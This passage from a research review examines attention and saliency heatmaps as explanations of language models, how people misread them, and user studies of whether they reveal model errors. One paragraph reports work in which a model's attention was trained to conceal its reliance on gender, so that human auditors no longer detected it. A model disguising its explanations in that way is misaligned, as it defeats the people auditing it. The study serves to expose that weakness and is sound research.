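| IFR | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| AttnLRP | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| VTRACE | 0.614 | 0.182 |

AttnLRP does clearly better than rollout when tokens are removed but only slightly better when they are restored. When the researchers ranked only image patches, rollout did better than AttnLRP at restoration on three of the six sets, so a method that ignores most of the model can still compete on some tests. VTRACE did best in this table, but it is the researchers' own method, and the comparison leaves out AT2 and raw attention. VTRACE used 31 GB of memory for about 3,000 tokens, while AttnLRP used 87 GB.

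*Matryoshka attribution* also tests AttnLRP, but for scoring a model's internal components instead of its input words. AttnLRP did worse than a method that learns its scores by intervening on the model. This result and the success of learned head weights both suggest that it is better to base scores on measured interventions than on hand-chosen propagation rules, at least when the goal is to predict the effects of interventions.

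### When is a score no longer an attention explanation?

We can test whether a corrected score is still an attention explanation by keeping the text the same and asking about a different output. Rollout and flow, like raw attention, give the same scores whether we ask why a review is "positive" or why it is "negative", so they are still attention explanations. Scores built from value vectors are a borderline case. They describe the information that attention moves, but they can't show which label that information supports without the gradient of an output.

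Gradient-weighted attention gives different scores for the two labels, so it is a saliency method by the definition used so far, even though its formula contains attention weights. AttnLRP is even more clearly a saliency method. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the kind of propagation AttnLRP uses as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which makes it closely related to gradient times input.

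AT2 combines features of saliency methods and attention scores. Its coefficients come from measured effects on outputs, but once they are fixed, its scores for a single generated word depend only on the attention weights at that position. Two candidates for the next word would therefore get the same explanation. AT2 can estimate which tokens influenced the word the model wrote, but not why the model produced that word rather than another.

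### Changing the model instead of the score

Some researchers have tried to train models whose raw attention weights need no correction. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) started from the finding that shuffling attention weights in LSTM classifiers often has little effect. They attributed this to hidden states being too similar, which they measured by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them. A conicity of 1 means all the hidden states point in the same direction.

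"Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models" proposes two changes to the LSTM that make its hidden states less alike. The Orthogonal LSTM removes from each hidden state the part that points in the same direction as the average of the earlier ones. The Diversity LSTM adds a training penalty for conicity, a measure of how closely the hidden states align with their average. On IMDb reviews, the penalty reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. The resulting attention weights agreed better with gradients, and shuffling them affected predictions more. People preferred the new heatmaps in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset, though their preferences measure how plausible the heatmaps seem, not how accurately they reflect the model's reasoning.

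In the paper's own results, a simple network that ignores context scored 88.3% on IMDb, nearly the same as the Diversity LSTM, and did slightly better on the short film reviews of SST (80.05% against 79.95%). On these datasets, the weights may be easier to interpret because the Diversity LSTM makes little use of context. That can't be the whole explanation, since it scored five points higher than the simple network on Amazon reviews.

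Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to keep each hidden state close to its own word. They concatenated the word's embedding with the hidden state, added the embedding to it, penalised the distance between the two, or trained the model to guess masked words as well as labels. They conclude that these changes make attention a more credible explanation in recurrent classifiers. However, they define a faithful explanation as one that highlights the words a human reader would consider relevant, and Jacovi and Goldberg would call such an explanation plausible.

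The recent comparisons include neither approach and explain transformers as their developers trained them. Retraining a large language model to improve its heatmaps would be expensive. Transformers also have some of these features already, since every attention layer has a residual path and BERT was trained to predict masked words. Brunner and colleagues still found heavy mixing between words in BERT's hidden states. A hidden state can retain its own word's information while also taking in information from other words.

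## Do people read a heatmap as it was meant?

People broadly understand that a darker word has a higher score, but they don't treat equally dark words as equally important. In experiments with coloured sentences, their ratings of importance also varied with a word's length, the colours of the words around it and how many heatmaps they had already seen. Sometimes the ratings reflected what people themselves thought of the word. Colour still had by far the largest effect, so these distortions matter mainly when several words have similar shades. They are a separate problem from faithfulness, because people can misread a perfectly faithful score.

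### 7,500 ratings of random colours

The most detailed study is *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each of them 150 short sentences from online reviews. The model's supposed task was to judge whether each sentence was positive or negative. Each word had a background between white and pure red. Participants rated how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). This produced 7,500 ratings.

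The colours were actually random rather than a model's scores, and they differed from one participant to the next, so the results don't depend on any particular saliency method or attention head. They should apply to attention heatmaps as much as to saliency heatmaps. The colours were also unrelated to the words, so long words were no darker on average than short ones. If long words got higher ratings, colour can't have been the reason. But random heatmaps often make no sense. A full stop might be deep red, for example, and this may have encouraged people to rely on their own judgement.

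Nobody has defined which shade of red deserves a 5, so no rating in this experiment is right or wrong. The researchers could only look for systematic differences between the ratings of words with the same colour.

### How the statistical model separates colour from the rest

One could compare long and short words of the same shade, but long words also tend to be rarer, and they may appear in different kinds of sentence. Schuff and colleagues therefore estimated all the influences together with a generalised additive mixed model. It assumes that each rating comes from an underlying sense of importance, which is a sum of separate contributions:

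sense of importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + adjustment for the person

Each f is a curve that the model fits to the ratings. It can rise, fall or bend, and the fitting procedure flattens it if the evidence for an effect is weak. The full model also has terms for pairs of factors, such as colour and word length.

Six cut points convert the sum into a rating from 1 to 7. In this experiment, a sum between 3.29 and 5.15 corresponds to a 4, and one between 5.15 and 7.10 to a 5. Suppose a short word has a sum of 5.0, and a longer word in the same red gets 0.3 more because of its length. The most likely rating is then 4 for the short word and 5 for the longer one. Over many ratings, though, the extra 0.3 raises the average by only about 0.15 points, because the cut points are roughly 2 apart.

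The adjustment for the person accounts for the fact that some people give high ratings to everything and some people's ratings respond more strongly to colour. Both differences were large, so even if a designer removed every other distortion, two people could still look at the same shade and disagree about how much the word mattered.

### Influences besides colour

Ratings rose as the colour deepened, levelling off or wavering only near the deepest red. The test statistic was 729 for colour and between 1.6 and 4.5 for the other significant factors. This statistic measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, but colour also had by far the largest effect on ratings in the fitted curves.

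Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured box behind it, so the reader sees more red. Beyond eight characters the ratings fell again, which the size of the box can't explain. Designers of text displays already know about this kind of bias. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) presents a tool that shades distinctive words in yellow, and mentions that the shading does not correct for word length.

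People also judged colours by comparison. A word got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker, even if its own shade stayed the same. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings too, perhaps because a longer sentence is more likely to contain a darker word. One participant counted four levels of highlighting in "Absolutely amazing job!" and wrote that "Absolutely" "seems to be the third darkest so that's why I chose 3".

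Comparing shades in this way makes sense when a tool rescales the scores within each text, as many do, because a shade then has meaning only relative to the darkest word. In this experiment, though, the colours were on a fixed scale, so a medium red meant the same score in every sentence, but people didn't read it that way. Anyone who compares heatmaps of two different documents could make the same error.

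At the same shade, people also rated strongly positive and strongly negative words higher than neutral ones, and they rated slightly positive words lowest. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people replaced the hard question of what mattered to the model with the easier question of what would matter to them. One participant, who saw a red full stop after "Room was amazing", couldn't see why it would be important and gave it a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

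This last habit, discounting colours that seem unreasonable, is the most worrying one for anybody who uses heatmaps to look for faults. Sundararajan and colleagues' heatmap marked the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which was useful because no sensible person would have chosen that word. A reader with this habit will tend to overlook such cases.

Ratings also rose during the experiment and were still rising at the 150th sentence. Schuff and colleagues think people held back high ratings at first in case something more extreme came later. The researchers had left out a training phase to see such effects. An auditor who has looked at only ten heatmaps may read them differently from one who has looked at hundreds.

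Some participants also treated a barely visible tint as no colour, and so took the word to have no importance, although the scale was continuous. One of them wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name".

### Which effects appeared again

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, German sentences and a model that was supposedly checking facts. A third experiment showed 60 people English reviews coloured by real integrated-gradients scores from a sentiment classifier. It compared three displays, so only about 3,000 of its 9,000 ratings were for the ordinary heatmap.

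Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues then used 150 Wikipedia sentences in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), again with fact-checking as the supposed task. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw colours based on SHAP scores. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on ratings of ordinary heatmaps.

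| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Time in the experiment | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank among the sentence's colours | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
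| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Word's sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not tested | not tested |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |

Besides colour, only word length had an effect in all five experiments, and time had an effect in four of them. The other factors were less consistent. The table contains 42 tests of factors other than colour, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of those would come out as "yes" by luck if no factor mattered. The effect of capital letters with random colours on Wikipedia sentences could be such a case, because it only just passed the threshold (p = 0.042). Word frequency and position each had an effect in only one experiment, but those results are too strong to dismiss as luck (both p < 0.001). A "no" can also be wrong, especially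 in the integrated-gradients experiment, which had fewer than half as many ratings per display as the first experiment. Its result for sentiment narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.06).

The entry for capital letters with SHAP is based on the published statistics (p = 0.71), although the paper's text lists this effect as reproduced.

In German, ratings rose with word length up to about 15 characters and then levelled off, possibly because German words are longer. The effect of time levelled off halfway through. Numbers such as "one" and expressions of time such as "today" got much higher ratings than punctuation marks of the same colour. The differences were 1.39 and 1.70 on the model's underlying scale, which I estimate to be roughly 0.8 and 1 point on the seven-point scale. Dates and figures are what a person would check when testing a claim, so people seem to add their own idea of the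 task to the colours, as they did with emotional words in reviews.

The same five researchers ran all these experiments, with almost the same interface and the same type of analysis. The participants were mostly paid crowdworkers who rated one word at a time, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to doctors, auditors or engineers, or to people who look over a whole page of coloured text.

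### "New" and "York"

A heatmap colours each word separately, but people read many words as parts of phrases. In a sentence about a company "headquartered in New York since its IPO", "York" is half of a name. Jacovi and colleagues wanted to know whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems to readers.

They distinguished two effects, using terms from psychology. Assimilation pulls a word's rating towards the colour of its neighbour. If "New" is dark red and "York" is medium red, people rate "York" as more important than its own colour would suggest. Contrast pushes the rating away from the neighbour's colour. If "since" is dark red and "York" is medium red, "York" seems less important.

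The researchers treated two neighbouring words as belonging together if a grammatical analysis put them in the same smallest phrase and the pair ranked in the top eighth of word pairs for how strongly they are associated in a large collection of Wikipedia sentences. "Ice hockey" and "New Zealand" meet both conditions. "Is a" doesn't, because the two words often appear together but don't form a phrase.

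With random colours, people's rating of a word shifted towards the shade of the word on its left (assimilation) if the two belonged to the same phrase and the rated word had a medium shade. Ratings shifted away from the shade of unrelated neighbours on either side (contrast). A neighbour on the right in the same phrase had no significant effect, so "New" affected ratings of "York", but "York" did not significantly affect ratings of "New". Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people take in a familiar phrase as a whole, which blends its colours, and compare unrelated words one by one, which exaggerates the differences.

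The results differed with SHAP scores, where the only significant effect came from a neighbour on the right in the same phrase. The effect was assimilation when the rated word was pale and contrast when it had a medium shade. Jacovi and colleagues think this may be because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words are related, whereas random scores are not. The smaller number of participants may also have contributed. Two of the three significant results with random colours were close to the threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049). I think neighbouring colours do affect how people read a word, but nobody can yet reliably predict the direction of the effect for a real heatmap.

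Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should score single words. If "New York" had one colour, readers would not have to work out what the importance of "York" alone could mean. Scoring whole phrases would also help with cases like "not good". But somebody would have to decide where each phrase begins and ends, which would add another choice that readers cannot see in the heatmap.

### Bar charts

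The third experiment by Schuff and colleagues tested two alternatives to the ordinary heatmap. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences with each display.

The first alternative was a bar chart, which showed each word's score as a bar in a box of fixed size, separate from the text. Long and short words with the same score therefore got bars of the same size. The bottom of the box stood for 0 and the top for 1, so the reader always had two reference points.

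The effect of word length disappeared, with an almost perfectly flat fitted curve. This supports the idea that the larger coloured area behind long words had caused the bias. People otherwise responded to bar height much as they did to colour, although their ratings were about 0.4 points lower overall by my conversion.

People still compared words with each other when scores were shown as bars, which Schuff and colleagues had expected to prevent this. They rated a word lower when others in the sentence had higher scores, even though every bar had a visible 0 and 1. These comparisons therefore can't come only from the lack of a scale, and adding a colour key to a heatmap may not prevent them either.

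### Corrected colours

The second alternative kept the heatmap and changed the colours to offset the expected misreading. Schuff and colleagues used the statistical model from their first experiment for this. For each word, it predicts how important the word will seem in its actual sentence, and how important the same score would seem in a neutral reference sentence:

bias = predicted importance in this sentence − predicted importance in the reference sentence

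The program makes a word slightly paler if its bias is positive and slightly darker if it is negative. Changing one word's colour changes the rank of the others, so the program goes through the sentence repeatedly, making smaller changes each time. For "many thanks 2scompany ...", it makes "thanks" paler and the other three darker.

In the published examples, the procedure removed between 76% and 100% of the predicted bias. That only shows that the program followed the model. The ratings from new participants are a much better test, and the table uses them to compare the three displays.

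| Factor | Ordinary heatmap | Bars | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | no | yes |
| Time in the experiment | no | yes | no |
| Rank among the sentence's scores | yes | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | no | no | yes |
| Word's sentiment | no | no | yes |
| Capital letters | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |

Time had no significant effect on how people read the corrected heatmap, and its curve was almost flat. Schuff and colleagues count this as a success for the correction, but time had no significant effect with the ordinary heatmap in this experiment either (p = 0.26), so there may have been little to correct. Word length still had an effect after the correction, though of a different shape. Sentence length, sentiment and capital letters had significant effects only with the corrected heatmap, so on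 this evidence the correction introduced more distortions than it removed.

The reference may be part of the problem. To find a neutral one, the researchers generated about 10,000 random combinations of word and sentence properties and chose the one with the middle prediction. This was a word of 24.6 characters in a sentence of 4.1 words. They had excluded words of 20 or more characters when fitting the model, so the reference lies outside the data they used to fit it. The corrected heatmaps also raised ratings overall by about 0.7 points, and the unusual reference could have caused this too.

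A more basic objection is that the correction assumes an average reader, although people differed a lot in how they responded to colour. Someone who already reads the colours accurately would read the corrected version less accurately. The adjusted shades also no longer match the scores, so anyone who wants the original numbers needs a second display. Bars are a simpler remedy, and they removed the one distortion that appeared in every experiment.

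### Accurate displays and popular ones

Readers may not like the more accurate display, though. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to sort 200 research abstracts each by type of study. One version of the display was plain text. The others showed attention weights from a transformer's last layer, averaged over heads, as background colour, as the darkness of the letters or as a bar under each word.

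The experts rated the bars least helpful, at 1.75 out of 5 for systematic reviews, compared with 2.58 for background colour. On a scale where lower numbers mean less effort, background colour scored 42, plain text 50, letter darkness 54 and bars 57. None of the attention displays did well, and the experts were least frustrated with plain text. Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful the displays seemed, not how accurately people read them, so their findings don't contradict the results for word length. A study of five people is also weak evidence about experts in general, but it suggests that bars which work for an eleven-word review may be tiring in a whole abstract.

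Bars need a visible scale. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reviews research on displays for biased news and reports that continuous bars convey amounts accurately but are hard to interpret without reference points. Highlighting draws attention to specific phrases, but how well it does so depends on how many phrases are highlighted and how strongly they contrast with the rest of the text.

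Some people can't work out what highlighting is supposed to tell them. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 people two explanations of why a model had classified reviews as fake or genuine. One coloured the words by relevance-propagation scores, and the other was a short list of reasons written by a language model. Participants found the written list easier to understand, with an average rating of 1.31 on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the list. One participant wrote of the highlighting, "I cannot understand what it means".

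The comparison measured preference, so it doesn't show that people understood the classifier better from the written reasons. A second model, instructed to use cues people find meaningful, wrote those reasons, and they may not have been the classifier's own. In the paper's example, the coloured review had also lost its capitals and punctuation, which makes it hard to read regardless of the colouring. Still, the comments are a useful addition to the rating experiments, where participants had to give a number even if the colours meant nothing to them.

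*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested three colour scales for image heatmaps with 455 people and found similar performance with all of them. People with visual impairments were less confident, and a scale designed for colour-blind readers did not close that gap and sometimes widened it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023), people judged whether saliency maps matched an object in a photograph. They judged continuous heatmaps differently from masks that only separate high scores from low ones, and they accepted maps that covered too much of an image more readily than maps that covered too little. A text tool that marks only the words above some threshold may therefore change what people conclude. The greater tolerance for maps that cover too much may not carry over to text, because words have no outline to match.

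No study appears to have directly compared printed numbers with colours for showing attention weights or saliency scores. The method Schuff and colleagues used could easily test this by printing "0.50" under a word instead of colouring it. Numbers should remove the effect of word length, since they all take up about the same space, and they might make scores easier to compare across sentences. I doubt they would stop people from discounting a high score on a full stop, because that reaction depends on what people expect the model to do rather than how they perceive the score.

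## When have heatmaps led people to wrong conclusions about a model?

Highlighting words can lead people to accept a model's wrong answer, though not in every task. In other experiments, people studied heatmaps and still couldn't predict what a model would do, or failed to reject a model with a planted fault. Heatmaps have also improved people's decisions, most clearly when the model was far more accurate than the people using it. Several of the experiments used photographs or X-rays, so their results may not hold for text.

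A wrong conclusion can have three causes. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels the review "Great cast, but I left early" as positive.

- Unfaithful score: the heatmap highlights "Great", but the classifier actually relied on "cast".
- Misread display: the heatmap highlights "early" because the word counted against "positive", and the reader takes it as a reason for the label.
- Overinterpreted score: "Great" did produce the label, and the reader concludes that the label must be correct.

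A better saliency method would prevent only the first mistake, and another colour would help with the second. The third can happen even when the scores and display are perfect, because a heatmap shows what led the model to its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Accepting wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to solve problems with help from an AI. In two of the three tasks, participants read 50 reviews of beers or books and judged whether each was positive or negative. Some worked alone, others saw the AI's answer and its percentage confidence, and another group also saw highlights on the words that LIME scored as most influential. Each condition had about 100 participants. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone, so always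 agreeing with it would not improve accuracy much.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when also shown highlights. The highlights made no significant difference overall, but people who saw them did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on 8. Suppose highlights make people 1 percentage point more accurate on the 42 and 5 points less accurate on the 8. On average, they would judge 0.42 more reviews correctly in the first group and 0.40 fewer in the second, so their total score would barely change even though they would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

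On the book reviews, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, people with highlights were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews by themselves, and so learned to rely on it less. In the third task, logic questions from a law school admission test, the explanations were written arguments, and they again made people more likely to accept wrong answers. In the main experiment, then, highlighted words made people more likely to accept wrong answers in one task and less likely in the other, so the paper's general conclusion that explanations make people accept advice whether or not it is correct is too broad for highlights.

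Highlights may have this effect because they change how people read. Among participants who said they had used the explanations, 27% in the beer task and 32% in the book task used them to read faster. One book review shows the risk. It opens with praise but ends negatively, and the AI wrongly called it positive. Bansal and colleagues point out that if the display highlights only the praise, a reader could easily stop there and miss the ending.

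More persuasive highlights did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate. One of the researchers picked out persuasive phrases by hand, and 53% of participants in the beer task found these useful, compared with 38% for LIME's highlights in the same kind of display. People preferred the hand-picked phrases even though, unlike LIME's highlights, they contained no information about how the model had reached its answer. The AI's confidence was a useful warning by itself, since in both review tasks seven of its eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident.

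### Agreeing more often

A heatmap improved people's decisions in an experiment by Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Crowdworkers, 80 in each condition, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. The model was a linear classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, and it was right on 87% of the reviews. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy was 61.9% among those who saw the model's answer, and 72.5% among those who also saw a heatmap of the ten words with the largest weights.

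Most of this accuracy can be explained by how often people agreed with the model. People with the heatmap followed it in 78.7% of cases. Since there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. If people follow the model in a share t of cases, with no ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, their accuracy will be

0.87t + 0.13(1 − t)

For t = 0.787, this gives 71.2%, only 1.3 points below the actual result. People followed right answers more often than wrong ones, but with the heatmap the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who agreed with everything would have scored 87%.

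Agreeing more often is a sensible strategy with a model this accurate, so the heatmap was useful. In the beer task, the same habit would have done harm, because always agreeing with the AI would have given 84% accuracy, while people who were shown the AI's confidence reached 89%.

Lai and Tan also tried colouring random words. People then followed the model in 73.4% of cases, significantly more often than when they saw its answer without a heatmap. The real heatmap was more persuasive than the random one, so the choice of words had some effect, but some of the extra trust came simply from seeing highlights. Telling people that the model was only 50% accurate also increased their trust in it, so almost any added detail may make a prediction look better founded.

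The real heatmap was faithful, because its colours came directly from the model's weights, but it was easy to misread. Lai and Tan used darker blue for words with larger weights, whether they pointed to "genuine" or "deceptive", because showing the direction could have given away the model's answer. A reader who took every dark word as a reason for that answer could be wrong about some of them.

Highlights may also change whether people regard an answer as a mistake. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) tested this with photographs that a model had misclassified. In one example, the official label was "pot pie", the model answered "lemon", and the explanation highlighted lemon pulp. For ambiguous cases like this, the average correctness rating in one set of photographs was 3.04 with the highlight and 2.83 without it. This is weak evidence, because the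 difference is small and the researchers found it by regrouping the photographs after the experiment. People may also have been right to rate these answers higher, since the highlight showed them what the model had responded to.

### Predicting and changing a model's output

People who understand a classifier should be able to predict its output and know which words to change to get a different one. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested both abilities with 173 crowdworkers, about 25 in each group. Participants first guessed whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake. They then edited the review to make the model change its label, without altering the experience the review described. They could see how each edit affected the model's confidence.

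All groups except the controls saw highlights while editing the 20 training reviews, but nobody saw any on the 10 test reviews. The two models were a linear model and BERT.

| Model and highlights | Correct guesses | Labels changed in training | Labels changed in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no highlights | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Linear, its own word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% |
| BERT, no highlights | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
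| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT, word weights from a linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| BERT, the same weights and a list of cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

None of the highlights significantly improved people's guesses. Arora and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results, but consider their own study stronger evidence because participants could test their ideas on the model.

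Participants in the LIME group often edited highlighted words, but this didn't help them lower the model's confidence. In this group, 67% of first replacements fell on the most highlighted fifth of the text, more than in any other group. About 20% would have fallen there if people had ignored the highlights. During training, the LIME group lowered the model's confidence by an average of 10.2 points, compared with 10.7 for people without highlights. Unfaithful scores are a likely cause, because people who saw integrated gradients did significantly better. We can't be sure, since a participant may pick the right word and replace it with one that has the same effect on the model.

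The linear model's highlights showed the weights it actually used, so unfaithful scores can't explain its results. People who saw the highlights changed far more labels during training than the control group, but they were no better at guessing the model's labels. Their advantage in changing labels almost disappeared once the highlights were removed. The model's label depends on the sum of many weights, so learning a few strong words from one review's heatmap, even a faithful one, isn't enough to predict the label of the next.

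The most useful aid was a list of 40 cue words, 20 for each label, taken from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. The linear model agreed with BERT on 88% of reviews. People who had seen the list changed 31.6% of labels in the test, even though they could no longer look at it. Unlike a heatmap, which describes a single review, a list like this describes patterns that hold across many reviews.

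Saliency maps helped slightly more in an image experiment, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a photograph, after showing them 12 similar photographs and the network's results for them. People who also saw saliency maps for these examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't. The difference was just significant (p = 0.045), and both groups still made many mistakes. The maps led people to notice the kinds of features that maps can highlight, but it was unclear whether this made them pay less attention to other properties of the image.

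Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, found no benefit from saliency maps. The five methods they call "attention based", including LIME, relevance propagation and a gradient method, are saliency methods, so the paper doesn't test attention weights despite its title. The task was to recognise birds in photographs. The researchers divided 180 students into nine groups. Five groups saw saliency maps, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the model's predictions.

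The students then predicted which images the model would classify correctly. Akula and Zhu counted trust as justified when a student correctly predicted that the model would succeed, and distrust as justified when a student correctly predicted that it would fail. Their measure of reliance combines the two. They report no significant difference in trust or reliance between the saliency groups and the group without explanations. Students did significantly better with two of the alternatives, one that scores the importance of concepts such as stripes and one that shows how the image would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

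The results section doesn't give the groups' trust scores, and groups of about 20 are too small to rule out a modest benefit like the one in the cat and horse experiment. The satisfaction ratings are clearer. On a scale from 0 to 9, students rated the saliency methods between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness and the other three explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. The study is reasonable evidence that these students got little from saliency maps of birds, but it can't support a conclusion about attention weights in language models.

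### Overlooking a fault

An engineer who uses heatmaps to check a model often doesn't know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a mark, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class so that the model would learn to use it as a shortcut. To confirm the fault, they added the mark to other images and counted how often the model switched to that class.

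The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who weren't warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with saliency maps, while a sound model got 4 in both cases. The maps made people more cautious about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. With a warning, the median for the faulty model with saliency maps was still 3. Only people who had both a warning and scores for named concepts rejected it, with a median of 2.

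A heatmap can highlight only what is in the input. If a review classifier has learned to react to a particular name, its heatmaps can't show this for reviews that don't mention the name. An engineer who inspects only such reviews would be wrong to conclude that the model has no shortcuts, even if all the scores are faithful.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps can raise false alarms. They compared maps of tagged hand X-rays with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1. Depending on the method, maps from a faulty model that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, while maps from a sound model that ignored it still scored 0.46 to 0.61. An engineer who saw only the sound model's maps might have wrongly concluded that it relied on the tag. When a faulty model relied on a less visible shortcut, a blurred background, none of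 the saliency methods reliably showed this.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation. It is less pessimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown shortcuts. Even when an explanation contains evidence of a shortcut, people still have to notice it.

Attention heatmaps can also mislead people who know what to look for. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports a test on models that predict people's occupations, where the use of gender had been the subject of an audit by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Three readers judged 66% of predictions to be influenced by gender when the model had ordinary attention, but 0% when its attention had been altered to hide its use of gender.

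### Preference, speed and better judgement

Studies that favour attention highlights often measure whether people like them. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) showed crowdworkers two copies of a film review and its label, each with three highlighted sentences, and asked which copy's highlights better supported the label. Over 166 reviews, workers preferred the sentences with the largest attention weights in 57% of cases and random sentences in 16%, and judged the rest equal. The researchers also trained a model to give more weight to sentences that people had marked as reasons for the label. Workers preferred this model's highlights in 43% of cases and those from ordinary attention in 20%.

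Bastings and Filippova cite this experiment as evidence that such training helps people finish a task faster, but it measured people's preferences, not their speed. It also used only reviews that both models had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether highlights help people notice mistakes. The highlights might make mistakes harder to notice. On reviews that both models got wrong, Strout and colleagues saw a tendency for the model trained on human reasons to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. They considered the sample too small to be conclusive.

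There is better evidence that highlights can save time. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber in which an AI proposed answers and highlighted words that matched the question. The highlights helped players decide more quickly whether to trust an answer.

Highlights have also helped people discover a model's limits. In another experiment in the same review, Springer and Whittaker used a system that judged the emotional tone of people's own writing and highlighted words. Participants correctly realised that it scored individual words and ignored context, and their opinion of it fell. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, deliberately trained an image classifier to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. Saliency maps rightly lowered people's trust in it. That was probably an easy case, because snow is easy to see and obviously not part of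 a wolf. A shortcut in text may be an ordinary word that nobody finds suspicious.

### Saliency maps alongside written explanations

Saliency maps can also counteract a more persuasive kind of explanation. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. An AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. It gave no explanation for 20 images, a saliency map for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both for the other 20. Participants then judged whether the finding was present.

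Accuracy across all the images did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with a written explanation alone than with a saliency map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Adding a map to the text therefore reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. The images were X-rays, so the result doesn't show that highlighted words would counteract a chatbot's persuasive text in the same way.

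The maps could mislead people too. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, not whether it was faithful to the model. When a map rated as good came with wrong advice, or one rated as poor came with correct advice, participants were 4.9 points less accurate with a saliency map than with no explanation. They seem to have treated the map's quality as a sign of whether the advice was correct. The maps also raised the average time per image from 36.0 to 39.6 seconds.

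Participants liked the written explanations best and the saliency maps least. They also thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations. Both models used the same classifier and had the same accuracy, so this false belief came only from the type of explanation.
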